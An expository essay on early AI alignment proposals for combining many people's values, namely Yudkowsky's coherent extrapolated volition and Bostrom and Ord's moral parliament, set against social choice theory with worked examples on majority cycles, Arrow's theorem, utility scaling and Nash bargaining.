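# How early AI alignment writing proposed to combine many people's values

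## The problem of combining values, and the theory that already existed

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want. The simplest case involves one machine and one person, but a powerful AI system would affect many people who want different things. From 2004 to about 2020, a small group of researchers asked what such a system should do. Some proposed that it work out what everyone would want if they were better informed, and act where those wishes agree. Others proposed giving rival moral views seats in an imagined parliament, or maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities (numbers that represent how much each person wants each outcome). Still others proposed bargaining, or dividing up the world's resources so that people would not need to agree.

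Economists, philosophers and political scientists had long studied a close relative of this problem in social choice theory, the study of rules that turn many people's preferences or judgments into one collective ranking or decision. They call these aggregation rules. Majority voting is an aggregation rule, and so is letting one person decide everything. Most alignment writers of the period made little use of this theory, although their proposals ran into difficulties that social choice theorists had already described.

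The period opens with Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), published by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013 (MIRI, 2013). Yudkowsky wanted an AI to act where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere". Much of the later argument took place on the online forum LessWrong. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, the forum started in February 2009 from posts that Yudkowsky had written for Overcoming Bias, a group blog whose other main contributor was Robin Hanson.

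Two university groups joined in. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it ran until April 2024. The institute counts AI alignment and moral uncertainty (how to act when unsure which moral theory is right) among the fields it helped to start. At Berkeley, the computer scientist Stuart Russell led the new Center for Human-Compatible AI, or CHAI. The Open Philanthropy Project supported its launch with a grant of $5,555,550 over five years (CHAI, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI*, 2016). The two groups also led a joint project on keeping AI systems from inadvertently acting against human values, as the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence describes it in *Value Alignment Problem*.

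### Majority cycles

Suppose a town lets an AI system decide what to build on an empty plot of land, and tells it to serve three residents, Ana, Ben and Chandra. The options are a clinic, a park and housing. The residents rank them like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | clinic | park | housing |
| Ben | park | housing | clinic |
| Chandra | housing | clinic | park |

Majority preference runs in a circle here, so the obvious instruction, to follow the majority, doesn't settle what the machine should build. Ana and Chandra prefer the clinic to the park, Ana and Ben prefer the park to housing, and Ben and Chandra prefer housing to the clinic. Whatever the machine builds, two of the three residents would have preferred the same alternative.

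Each resident of the town has a consistent ranking, but the machine gets an inconsistent one when it counts their votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) credits the discovery to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785.

A machine could break the circle by putting the options to a vote two at a time and dropping the loser, as committees often do. But then the result depends on the order of the votes, so whoever programs the order picks the winner, even if nobody's preferences change. If the first vote is between the clinic and the park, the clinic wins it and then loses to housing. If the first vote is between the park and housing, the park wins it and then loses to the clinic. If the first vote is between housing and the clinic, housing wins it and then loses to the park.

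### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet had studied one method of voting. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow instead started with conditions one might demand of an aggregation rule and asked which rules could meet them. The now standard version of his list has five conditions.

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule must work whatever rankings people happen to have.
- *Social ordering*: the rule must return a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
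- *The Pareto condition*: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one person whose strict preferences always become the collective's, whatever everybody else wants.

Arrow proved that when a group of two or more people has at least three options, no rule meets all five.

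Pairwise majority voting fails only the social ordering condition, as the town example shows. Other rules fail other conditions. Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda defended a points system in which each voter's last choice gets nothing, the next one up gets a point, and so on. This system never produces a cycle, but it breaks the independence condition. For example, if three people rank the options clinic, park, housing, and two people rank them park, housing, clinic, the park gets 7 points, the clinic 6 and housing 2. If the two park supporters then change their ranking to park, clinic, housing, the clinic rises to 8 points and beats the park, which still has 7. The group's ranking of the clinic and the park has reversed, even though no voter changed their own ranking of the two.

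The Pareto condition seems the hardest of the five to give up. Arrow thought one could dispute it only on "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". But it settles very little. If Ana, Ben and Chandra all rank a rubbish tip last, the condition rules out the tip. It doesn't determine the choice among the clinic, the park and housing, because each is Pareto-optimal, meaning that the machine can't switch to an option that is better for one resident without making another worse off. Most conflicts of value are like the choice among these three.

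Many sets of rankings produce no cycle, and with only two options majority voting meets all five conditions. Arrow's theorem shows only that, with three or more options, no rule fixed before people's preferences are known can be relied on to meet all five every time. A programmer who has to tell an AI how to combine wishes that nobody has yet worked out needs roughly this kind of rule.

People have drawn different lessons from Arrow's result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* contrasts two of them. William Riker, a political scientist, read the result as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, thought the problem was that Arrow had allowed his rules to use only rankings.

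### From rankings to utilities

A ranking is an *ordinal* preference. It records that Ana puts the clinic above the park and the park above housing, but not how much she would mind losing the clinic. The scores 3, 2, 1 and 1000, 2, 1 represent the same ranking because only their order matters.

In a 1944 book, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used gambles to measure strength of preference. Suppose Ana can choose between the park for certain and a lottery that gives her the clinic with probability *p* and housing otherwise. She takes the lottery when *p* is close to 1 and the park when it is close to 0, and somewhere in between she is indifferent. If she is indifferent at *p* = 0.8, then on a scale where housing is 0 and the clinic is 1, the park must be 0.8.

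This works for all of Ana's choices at once if those choices are consistent in a few ways. She must be able to compare any two gambles, and her preferences must not go round in circles. If she likes the clinic better than the park and the park better than housing, some mixture of clinic and housing must be exactly as good to her as the park. And swapping one prize for another that she likes equally well must make no difference to her. Under these conditions there is a function *U* that gives a number to every outcome, and the value of a gamble is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities:

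*U*(gamble) = *p*₁*U*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*U*(*x*₂) + … + *p*ₖ*U*(*x*ₖ)

Ana prefers whichever gamble has the higher value. Economists call *U* a von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility function.

The second half of the theorem matters more for combining values. Mongin and Pivato state in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that one can replace *U* by *aU* + *b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*, and that no other replacement preserves the formula. Multiplying Ana's numbers by 50 and adding 10, for example, gives the clinic 60, the park 50 and housing 10. The lottery that gave her the clinic with probability 0.8 is now worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50, the same as the park, so the new numbers predict the same choice as the old ones. This is true of every choice Ana could make, so her choices can't show that one set of numbers is right and the other wrong. Her utility has no natural zero or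 unit, like temperature measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The ratios between gaps do stay the same. On both scales, the step from housing to the park is four times the step from the park to the clinic.

For one person this freedom is harmless. It stops being harmless when a machine adds people up. Suppose that Ben and Chandra have answered questions about lotteries as well, and that the machine sets everyone's favourite at 1 and least favourite at 0:

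| | Clinic | Park | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chandra | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The park wins. But one may double all of Chandra's numbers, since the doubled numbers describe her choices equally well, and then the totals are 2.2, 1.8 and 2.5, and housing wins. Triple Ana's numbers instead, and the clinic wins with 3.6 against 3.4 for the park and 1.5 for housing. Each of the three options comes out on top under some choice of units, and in every case the residents have the same preferences. (Moving someone's zero does no damage here. Add 10 to all of Ana's numbers and every total rises by 10, which leaves the order alone.)

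A machine that adds people's utilities must put them in common units, which requires an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgment that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another person's loss. Even setting everyone's best option at 1 and worst at 0 is such a judgment. Arrow rejected these comparisons, writing that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. Sen showed in 1970 that replacing rankings with vNM utilities does not by itself get around Arrow's theorem, but that allowing interpersonal comparisons can.

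Alignment writers could not easily avoid comparing the strength of different people's preferences. Yudkowsky, for example, suggested that a weak and muddled preference among 60% of humanity might give way to a strong and clear one among 10%. That may well be sensible, but people's choices between gambles are not enough to show whose preference is stronger.

### Bargaining

Two people's utilities can be combined without a common unit. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can gain by cooperating in more than one way. A *bargaining problem* consists of the outcomes the two could reach together, each described by its utility to each person, and a *disagreement point*, which is what each gets if bargaining fails.

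Nash, a mathematician, asked what agreement two highly rational people would reach if they were equally skilled at bargaining and knew each other's preferences in full. He assumed that they would not settle for an outcome if another was better for both. If the situation looked the same from either side, they would gain equally. And if some of the outcomes they had passed over became unavailable, they would still make the same agreement. He then proved that only one solution fits. Write *u*₁ and *u*₂ for the utilities the two people get from an agreement, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ for their utilities at the disagreement point. They choose the agreement that makes the product of their gains as large as possible:

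(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Subtracting each person's utility at the disagreement point makes the choice of zero irrelevant. Multiplying the resulting gains also makes the choice of unit irrelevant, because tripling one person's utilities triples every product and doesn't change which option has the largest.

Nash's own example has two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap belongings but have no money. In his solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill values what he gives up at 8 and what he receives at 20, so he gains 12. Jack values what he gives up at 4 and what he receives at 9, so he gains 5. The sum of the gains is 17 and their product is 60. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack would gain 4, which would raise the sum to 18 but lower the product to 56. Someone maximising the sum would therefore leave the ball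 with Bill. Multiplying Jack's utilities by ten doesn't change his preferences, but it reverses that choice, because the sum is then 62 if Bill hands over the ball and 54 if he keeps it. The products become 600 and 560, so maximising the product still favours Nash's solution.

The drawback is that the outcome depends heavily on the disagreement point. Suppose two people are dividing 100 coins, and each one's utility is the number of coins they get. If both get nothing when talks fail, Nash's solution is 50 each. If one of them would still get 40 coins and the other nothing, the solution maximizes (*x* − 40) × (100 − *x*), where *x* is the first person's share. The maximum is at *x* = 70, so the split becomes 70 to 30. The result is the same whether that person earned the 40 coins or stole them. For people bargaining over what an AI should do, the disagreement point might be a world in which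 nobody builds the AI, or one in which the strongest party builds it alone. Nash's formula doesn't determine which one to use.

### What was available by 2004

The main results, with their dates, are these:

- 1785: Condorcet's majority cycle.
- 1950: Nash's solution to the bargaining problem.
- 1951: Arrow's theorem.
- 1953 and 1955: two papers by the economist John Harsanyi, which derive a collective utility that is a sum of individual utilities from the vNM conditions.
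- 1970: Sen's work on comparisons between people, and on a conflict between individual rights and the Pareto condition.
- 1973 and 1975: a theorem of Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, on why almost any voting rule with three or more possible winners sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences.

The newest of these was 29 years old when Yudkowsky wrote his essay in May 2004. They were not obscure, since Arrow had received the Nobel prize in economics in 1972 and Sen in 1998.

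## Coherent extrapolated volition, 2004: acting where extrapolated wishes agree

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI first predict what each person would want if they knew more, had thought for longer and were closer to the person they wish to be. It would then act on these predicted wishes where they agree. The machine in the town example, by contrast, used the three residents' existing rankings. Yudkowsky hoped that the prediction step would remove much of the conflict before the AI looked for agreement.

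Yudkowsky had in mind a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, which could reshape the world around whatever goal its programmers gave it. Other people had suggested giving such a machine a short list of good moral principles. Yudkowsky objected that the list might be wrong, and that a machine with a fixed goal would prevent anyone from changing that goal afterwards. He also didn't think the programmers deserved a bigger vote than anybody else. He wanted a procedure that would refer the choice of goal back to humanity and could correct the programmers' mistakes.

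### What a person would want

Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's *decision* from their *volition*. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him.

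Extrapolating Fred's wishes is easiest when he only lacks facts. He might also plan to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, when another week's thought would show him a simpler way. Or he might decide to kill Steve and explain that Steve hurts people. Suppose the AI inspects Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he would be horrified by the plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky would then leave the killing out of Fred's volition. Finally, the AI has to predict how people would influence one another, since nobody's opinions develop in isolation. Yudkowsky called this having "grown up farther together".

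The further a prediction moves from the actual Fred, the less obvious it is that the wish is still his. Yudkowsky used three provisional measures of what can go wrong:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. Perhaps the AI can say only that there is a 30% chance you will want a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. If you got the banana you wouldn't want it, and if you didn't get it you would complain.
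- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. Fred would agree about box B at once, so the distance is short. At medium distance he would need a long education before the wish seemed obvious. At long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

When a person's extrapolated volition is distant from their present wishes, acting on it can mean overruling them instead of helping them. Yudkowsky didn't want people to overrule each other on this basis. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision should stand, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky thought that people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives, and that machines called for different precautions.

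### How the wishes combine

Once the AI has predicted a wish, or a range of possible wishes, for everyone alive, it looks for *coherence* among them. Coherence increases with the number of people who actively support something, and more so if they feel strongly about it or have a settled philosophy behind it. It decreases with the number who actively oppose it, though muddled opposition counts for less. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong preference held by 10% of people could therefore block a muddled preference held by 60%.

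The rule also favours caution, because Yudkowsky thought it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it. The AI needs relatively little agreement to rule out one narrow set of futures, such as a particular disaster, and much more to steer humanity into a narrow set. Spread, muddle and distance also weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". Suppose our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky thought this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Where the future depends on choices humanity hasn't made yet, the AI should leave the options open.

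All this describes the direction in which each factor pushes. It isn't a formula, and Yudkowsky didn't offer one. To see what is missing, suppose each person's wish for or against an action has a strength *s*, and the AI multiplies it by a number *c* between 0 and 1 that shrinks with muddle, spread and distance. Adding up *c* × *s* over the supporters gives total support, and doing the same for the opponents gives total opposition. The AI then acts if

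total support > *k* × total opposition + *t*

where *k* is greater than 1 if opposition counts for more than support, and *t* is larger for actions that steer humanity into a narrower future.

Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 have a muddled wish for something, with *s* = 1 and *c* = 0.2, and 10 have an unmuddled wish against it, with *c* = 1. Total support is 12. With *t* at 0 and *k* at 1, if the opponents' wishes have strength 2, opposition is 20 and the AI holds back. If they have strength 1, opposition is 10 and the AI goes ahead, but if *k* is 2, it holds back in this case too. So the outcome for the same population depends on numbers that somebody has to choose.

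The strengths are the hardest of these numbers to justify, since they require comparing how strongly different people want things. The programmers would also need a way to measure how narrow a future is. It isn't obvious, for example, whether a world without malaria is a narrow set of futures or a broad one. And they would have to decide what counts as being "for" an action, which depends on the alternative. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chandra would all hate to see the plot of land stay empty, and that extrapolation doesn't change their rankings. They all prefer the clinic, the park and housing to an empty plot, so all three satisfy the rule, though only one will fit. But for each building, there is another that two of the three residents prefer, so the rule doesn't determine which one to build.

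### The change two days later

Yudkowsky changed his mind about these rules two days after drafting them. He left the original text in place and added a correction.

Yudkowsky had meant CEV to be an *initial dynamic*, the first procedure the AI would run. It would find out what humanity would want to run in its place, which might be a better way of extrapolating wishes, a constitution, or no AI of this kind at all. While writing, he had confused this with what he called a "Nice Place to Live", in which CEV keeps running and people live under it. Rules that require broad agreement before any major change might suit such a world. In an initial dynamic, he argued, they would be almost impossible to abolish, because abolishing them would take the same broad agreement.

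He therefore made the rules on coherence and influence optional. The initial dynamic could include them only if they didn't make it hard to replace, and a "sufficiently strong win" might rewrite all of it. The same worry about irreversible steps led him to start with a collective procedure, which could later allow individuals to decide, rather than with each individual's separate wishes.

The correction solves one problem, but it demotes the essay's only detailed rules for combining wishes. The initial dynamic still has to turn billions of wishes into one successor, and this may be the most important decision it ever makes. Without those rules, Yudkowsky often wrote of majorities, for instance when he suggested that the majority's volition could decide whether chimpanzees should become citizens, although he had earlier written that coherence was not a simple majority vote. The correction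 also removes the guarantee of extra caution about saying "yes" when the dynamic chooses its successor, where a mistake would matter most.

### Why wishes might agree

Much of the proposal's appeal depends on whether people would agree more after extrapolation than they do now. Yudkowsky gave several reasons to think they would. Some disagreements come from different guesses about facts, which knowing more would settle. Some come from poor reasoning. Others come from impulses that would matter less to people if they were who they wish to be, or from decisions they wouldn't want their volition to include at all.

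He also argued that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. Indians who hate Pakistan and Pakistanis who hate India want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. This works when the two hatreds have about equal weight, but if a large majority hates a small minority, most of the majority's hatred remains.

Predicting a population's wishes might be easier than predicting one person's. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition, but can't predict much about any individual. Such predictions could be enough for what he called emergency first aid, a limited set of measures that most people would predictably want. He guessed that the more obvious the need for a measure, the more likely extrapolated wishes were to converge on it. This seems plausible, but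 it also means that agreement is most likely where people's values conflict least.

### If they don't agree, or agree on something terrible

The procedure might show that humanity doesn't want anything coherent. Yudkowsky insisted that the AI must not force an answer in that case. It could extrapolate to a different distance, or try one alternative order for the steps of the calculation. If that didn't work, it should fail visibly and safely. An early version of the AI that met too much spread and muddle would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

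A procedure that runs smoothly but produces something awful is harder to guard against. Yudkowsky considered appointing a *Last Judge*, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He gave the judge so little power because he didn't want people in the present to dictate the future. An American from 1800 would have hated much about the America of 2000, including things that most people now count as progress. Yudkowsky was certain that something about a good future would horrify us too. This makes the judge's job very difficult, because they should also be horrified if the AI has gone wrong. Yudkowsky admitted that if he wrote down ten moral questions of the kind a judge might face, he wouldn't get all ten right.

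The programmers could stop the process before it became irrevocable, but they couldn't adjust a running CEV to suit themselves. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not", Yudkowsky wrote. If the first attempt failed, they might try another starting point, such as an idealised generic human, perhaps with an initial push toward altruism. He allowed them about three tries, because programmers who kept trying until they liked the result would be choosing the future themselves. Picking one of three options would give them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3), while picking one of sixteen would give them 4.

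Yudkowsky also described how his proposal could harm a minority. If only 20% of people cared about kindness even after extrapolation, the other 80% might vote to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since the voters would lose nothing by it. They might also disenfranchise the 20%, or make sure that they too grew up selfish. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to prohibit it in advance, even when a reader pressed him about inalienable rights. He argued that any such safeguard would add complexity and might forbid something better than he could foresee, and that writing his own morality into the system would defeat its purpose. The minority's main protection was therefore the Last Judge.

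### Order, mood and coffee

All of this assumes that each person has an extrapolated volition to find. In his 2008 post on morality, *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky treated a person's present values as an approximation to those they would hold after hearing all the arguments, so far as such an extrapolation is coherent. A commenter, Marcello, saw no reason to expect coherence even for one person. Which arguments you come to trust could depend on the order in which you hear them or on your mood. Your answer to some moral dilemmas might depend on whether you had just had a cup of coffee. Your values might have several possible end points, or never settle.

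Yudkowsky answered that the AI should act where coherence exists and nowhere else. This fits the 2004 essay, in which a wish carries less weight if it has a lot of spread, meaning it could go several ways. But Wei Dai, another commenter, asked why anyone should expect coherence. He imagined a hostile superintelligence that looks for an argument to convert you to some morality and make you stop listening to objections. If it could do this to you, and then convert someone else to a different morality, the moralities you each ended up with would depend as much on the arguments as on the people.

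Yudkowsky suggested that surely most people wouldn't want an AI to turn them into paperclips (the field's stock example of a worthless goal). Wei Dai replied that they hadn't yet heard the argument that would make them want it, and that humans had already started a Voluntary Human Extinction Movement. Yudkowsky then asked whether people's final views might at least cluster if one mapped every possible order of hearing the arguments. Wei Dai granted that they might, but thought the clusters could be accidents, because nothing in our past prepared human minds to hear every possible moral argument. The views most people ended up with could therefore be horrifying by our present standards.

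About a decade later, a commenter called orthonormal returned to the thread with a more modest defence. In orthonormal's example, the AI simulates 1,000 copies of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who live comfortably together and discuss what it should do until a large majority favours one plan. Orthonormal accepted that small changes to this set-up might lead to very different plans, but would still be fairly happy with a random draw from procedures of this kind. These views are consistent because a question can have many acceptable answers even if some answers are unacceptable.

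In that reply, Orthonormal gives up the idea that there is one answer to discover, which Yudkowsky had already partly given up. In 2004 he wrote that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results, and that he didn't mind as long as the results were good places to live. That may be enough for someone who mainly fears extinction, but it is less reassuring as a way to combine conflicting values. If Ana's extrapolated wish is for the clinic after one sequence of arguments and for the park after another, whoever sets the sequence can affect what gets built, much as whoever set the order of the votes did in the earlier example.

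### Whom to include

Yudkowsky restated the proposal in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. In this version, the AI should do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had better self-control. It should act on these wishes only to the extent that most people would predictably share them. The definition drops the clause about growing up together, but the article explains more clearly how to handle disagreement. If people agree that they don't want to become paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI protects them from becoming paperclips and doesn't interfere with their choice of toppings. If it can bring two people only one kind of juice, it looks for one they both like,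 and if there is none, it might flip a coin to decide who wins.

Arbital's first argument for extrapolating the wishes of everyone alive, and nobody else, is that it avoids being a jerk. Programmers would be jerks to other people if they gave everybody a volcano lair because they like volcano lairs themselves, or if they extrapolated only their friends' wishes. Arbital calls asking what everyone would want, and doing what they would all predictably agree on, "just about the least jerky thing you can do".

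There is also a political argument for extrapolating everyone's volition. Before anyone knows what the AI will compute, Alice can't easily persuade Carol that it should follow Alice's volition instead of Bob's, because Carol would have to believe that Alice's was more likely to match her own. Arbital describes extrapolating everyone as a Schelling point, an option that people can converge on without negotiating because it stands out. The hope is that rivals could agree on a procedure early, as two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree on how to measure it.

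This reasoning has to exclude animals, the dead and minds elsewhere in the universe, and Arbital considers each of them. If we ought to care about animals, most people's extrapolated wishes will include caring about them, and the AI will act on those wishes. If we ought not to, including animals in the extrapolation would make a mistake permanent. Extrapolated animals might also want things that nobody else could accept. But Arbital concedes that these two arguments would equally allow the people behind the project to extrapolate only themselves, since if including everyone else were right, their own extrapolated wishes would lead the AI to do so.

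So the case for drawing the line at living humans depends mostly on a third, political argument, that living humans can support, tolerate or fight the project, while animals and the dead can't. But infants and tribes that have never heard of AI can't either. Arbital includes them for other reasons: leaving them out seems unkind, they will live in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might object, and the boundary stays simple. These are decent reasons, but they mean the line is based partly on fairness and partly on who can oppose the project.

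A critic in the comments objected to both parts. Someone rich might propose weighting people by their present influence, someone old-fashioned might include every human who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might include future generations. The critic didn't think any of these options stood out enough to settle the matter. The critic also argued that if the aim is to avoid conflict, each party needs enough influence to have no reason to defect, and equal weights would drastically cut the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. This is the problem of the disagreement point again, since people who could do well without an agreement will expect more from one. Someone replied by pointing to newly added sections of the article, but doubted that the critic would find them satisfying.

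One of those sections returns to the selfish majority, now 90% of humanity. Arbital suggests extrapolating everyone first, then separately extrapolating the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution. The contributors' volition can only approve or reject the result. If it rejects it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. If the contributors' volition also rejects this version, the AI shuts down. This protects the minority better than a Last Judge could, provided the contributors belong to it. But it also gives the people who build the AI a veto that nobody else has, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's earlier view that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

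In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky acknowledged another danger, crediting Thomas Cederborg. Suppose the extrapolated volitions bargain, and if they fail to agree, the AI picks one person at random to rule. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. If a heaven is worth 1, failure has an expected value for the other 99% of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. The 1% could demand every resource in the universe in exchange for doing no harm, and the rest would do better to accept. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to use a random dictator as the fallback for bargaining. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV.

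By then Yudkowsky no longer saw CEV as a job for the first powerful AI. According to Arbital, a first system should carry out some limited task that removes the immediate danger, and CEV is a goal that everyone on a project might accept for their second. Technical research was MIRI's main focus until about 2022, and it has since turned to warning against the race to superintelligence (MIRI 2025). In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares still oppose locking the future into the values of people alive now. They also still think that humanity should build superintelligence someday, but they want everyone to back off from building it for the foreseeable future. They don't mention CEV there.

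## The moral parliament, from 2009: delegates for moral theories

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord considered one person who is unsure which moral theory is true, rather than the disagreeing people in Yudkowsky's proposal. Such a person might think that utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much happiness as possible, is probably right, but still suspect that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. In *Moral uncertainty*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Bostrom (2009) suggested that this person imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates, and do what the parliament decides. Alignment writers later gave the seats to people instead of theories.

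### The trouble with averaging

When people are unsure about facts, the standard advice is to maximise expected value, as Ana did when she compared lotteries. People who are unsure about moral theories could do the same, multiplying the score an option gets under each theory by their *credence* in that theory (how likely they think it is to be true). Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness.

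Bostrom saw two problems. Under many moral theories, there is nothing you should always maximise. And even theories that add up good consequences may not share a scale, which is the same problem that arises in comparing utility between people. For example, creating a new person who is happy, but less happy than everyone else, might add 5 units to total happiness and take 2 units off average happiness. If you are torn between caring about the total and the average, you need to know how many units of one are worth a unit of the other, and neither theory contains the answer.

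The alternatives to averaging have problems too. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate these problems with the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner and divides her credence among four moral views. The first view is that only human welfare matters, the second includes all vertebrates, the third includes all animals, and the fourth is an absolute ban on eating pork.

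| | Human welfare (40%) | Vertebrate welfare (30%) | Animal welfare (10%) | No pork (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | allowed | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Linguine with clams | wrong | allowed | wrong | allowed |
| Lentil curry | wrong | wrong | allowed | allowed |

(The curry is "wrong" on two of the views only because they require Kira to maximise welfare, and she would enjoy it least.)

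If Kira follows the theory she finds most likely, she eats the pork pie, although she is 60% sure that this is wrong. That rule also depends on how she counts theories. Someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism would have to switch to egoism after dividing utilitarianism into ten versions with 9% each. If Kira instead picks the dish most likely to be allowed, she eats the clams, which have a 50% chance of being allowed. But this ignores how much is at stake. Her choice of dinner barely affects human welfare, while on the other views she might be paying for the slaughter of creatures that matter, or breaking an absolute rule.

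Maximising expected choiceworthiness does take the stakes into account, and Newberry and Ord think it would probably recommend the lentil curry. Its weakness is *fanaticism*, where a theory with very high stakes could govern most of what Kira does even if she is almost certain it is false. An example is a theory on which killing an insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human.

### Seats, bargaining and a pretended lottery

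In Bostrom's parliament, each moral theory gets seats in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates bargain, for example by trading support on one issue for support on another, and then they vote. They believe the result will be decided by a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, and that is the one you should choose.

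To see what the pretence is for, suppose you want to spend a legacy well. You have 60% credence that only humans matter and 40% that all animals do, which gives 60 "human" delegates and 40 "animal" delegates. The money could pay for a clinic, an animal sanctuary, or a vaccine against a disease that people share with farm animals. Each theory scores the options on its own scale:

| | Clinic | Sanctuary | Vaccine |
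|---|---|---|---|
| Only humans matter (60 seats) | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| All animals matter (40 seats) | 0 | 10 | 7 |

If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes wins, the 60 would vote for the clinic and have no reason to talk to the other 40. If they believe a lottery will decide, the 60 expect a score of only 6 when everyone votes for their favourite, and the 40 expect 4. Both sides do better by agreeing to vote for the vaccine, which gives each of them 7. The vaccine then gets all 100 votes and wins. Because the lottery never takes place, there's no risk of ending up with an option that hardly any delegate supports.

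This works only if delegates keep their promises, because once everyone else is voting for the vaccine, a human delegate can raise their side's expected score from 7 to 7.03 by switching to the clinic. It also requires a compromise option or another issue on which to trade votes. If the clinic and the sanctuary are the only options and this is the only decision, the clinic wins by 60 to 40, just as it would under ordinary majority rule.

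In Bostrom's example, a person has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The utilitarian delegates give up their influence on most issues in exchange for more influence on the few they care about most. The person therefore gives part of their income to research on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similar permanent disaster) and otherwise lives selfishly.

Bostrom called the parliament "a kind of metaphor" and admitted that it was under-determined. He added in a comment that he and Ord wanted to rule out blackmail among delegates but had no full account of what that meant. He also said they had no rule for setting the agenda. This omission matters because whoever set the order of the votes in the town example could pick the winner.

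### The 2014 attempt to formalise it

In 2014, LessWrong users tried to turn the metaphor into a model. They borrowed their format from Polymath, a project in which mathematicians work on a problem together by posting small steps in blog comments. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* asked what properties the model should have and how exactly the delegates should negotiate.

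One commenter imagined somebody on their deathbed with a single choice left. Option A is a tiny bit better than option B according to the slightly more probable theory, but vastly worse according to the other. With only one choice, the delegates have nothing to trade, so A wins even though much more is at stake under the second theory. Someone suggested in reply that the delegates should bargain before they know which decisions they will face.

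Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, sketched a reason to want this anyway. Suppose you have equal credence in three theories, and they rank three options as Ana, Ben and Chandra ranked the clinic, the park and housing. When the parliament has to choose between just two of the options, there is no room for the bargaining that was supposed to make it better than a simple vote. Two-thirds of the delegates outvote the rest, and the choices form Condorcet's circle. Cotton-Barratt, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill had proved a similar result for related procedures, and Cotton-Barratt thought roughly the same proof would work here.

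Other commenters wanted to replace voting with Nash's bargaining solution. Somebody then asked whether the parliament was just a complicated way of taking an average. Cotton-Barratt answered with an example in which you have credence 2/3 in Theory 1 and 1/3 in Theory 2. You will face either a choice between A and B or a choice between C and D, with equal probability. Under Theory 1, A is better than B and C is better than D, and the gap between A and B is twice the gap between C and D. Under Theory 2, B is better than A and D is better than C, and the gap between D and C is larger than the gap between B and A.

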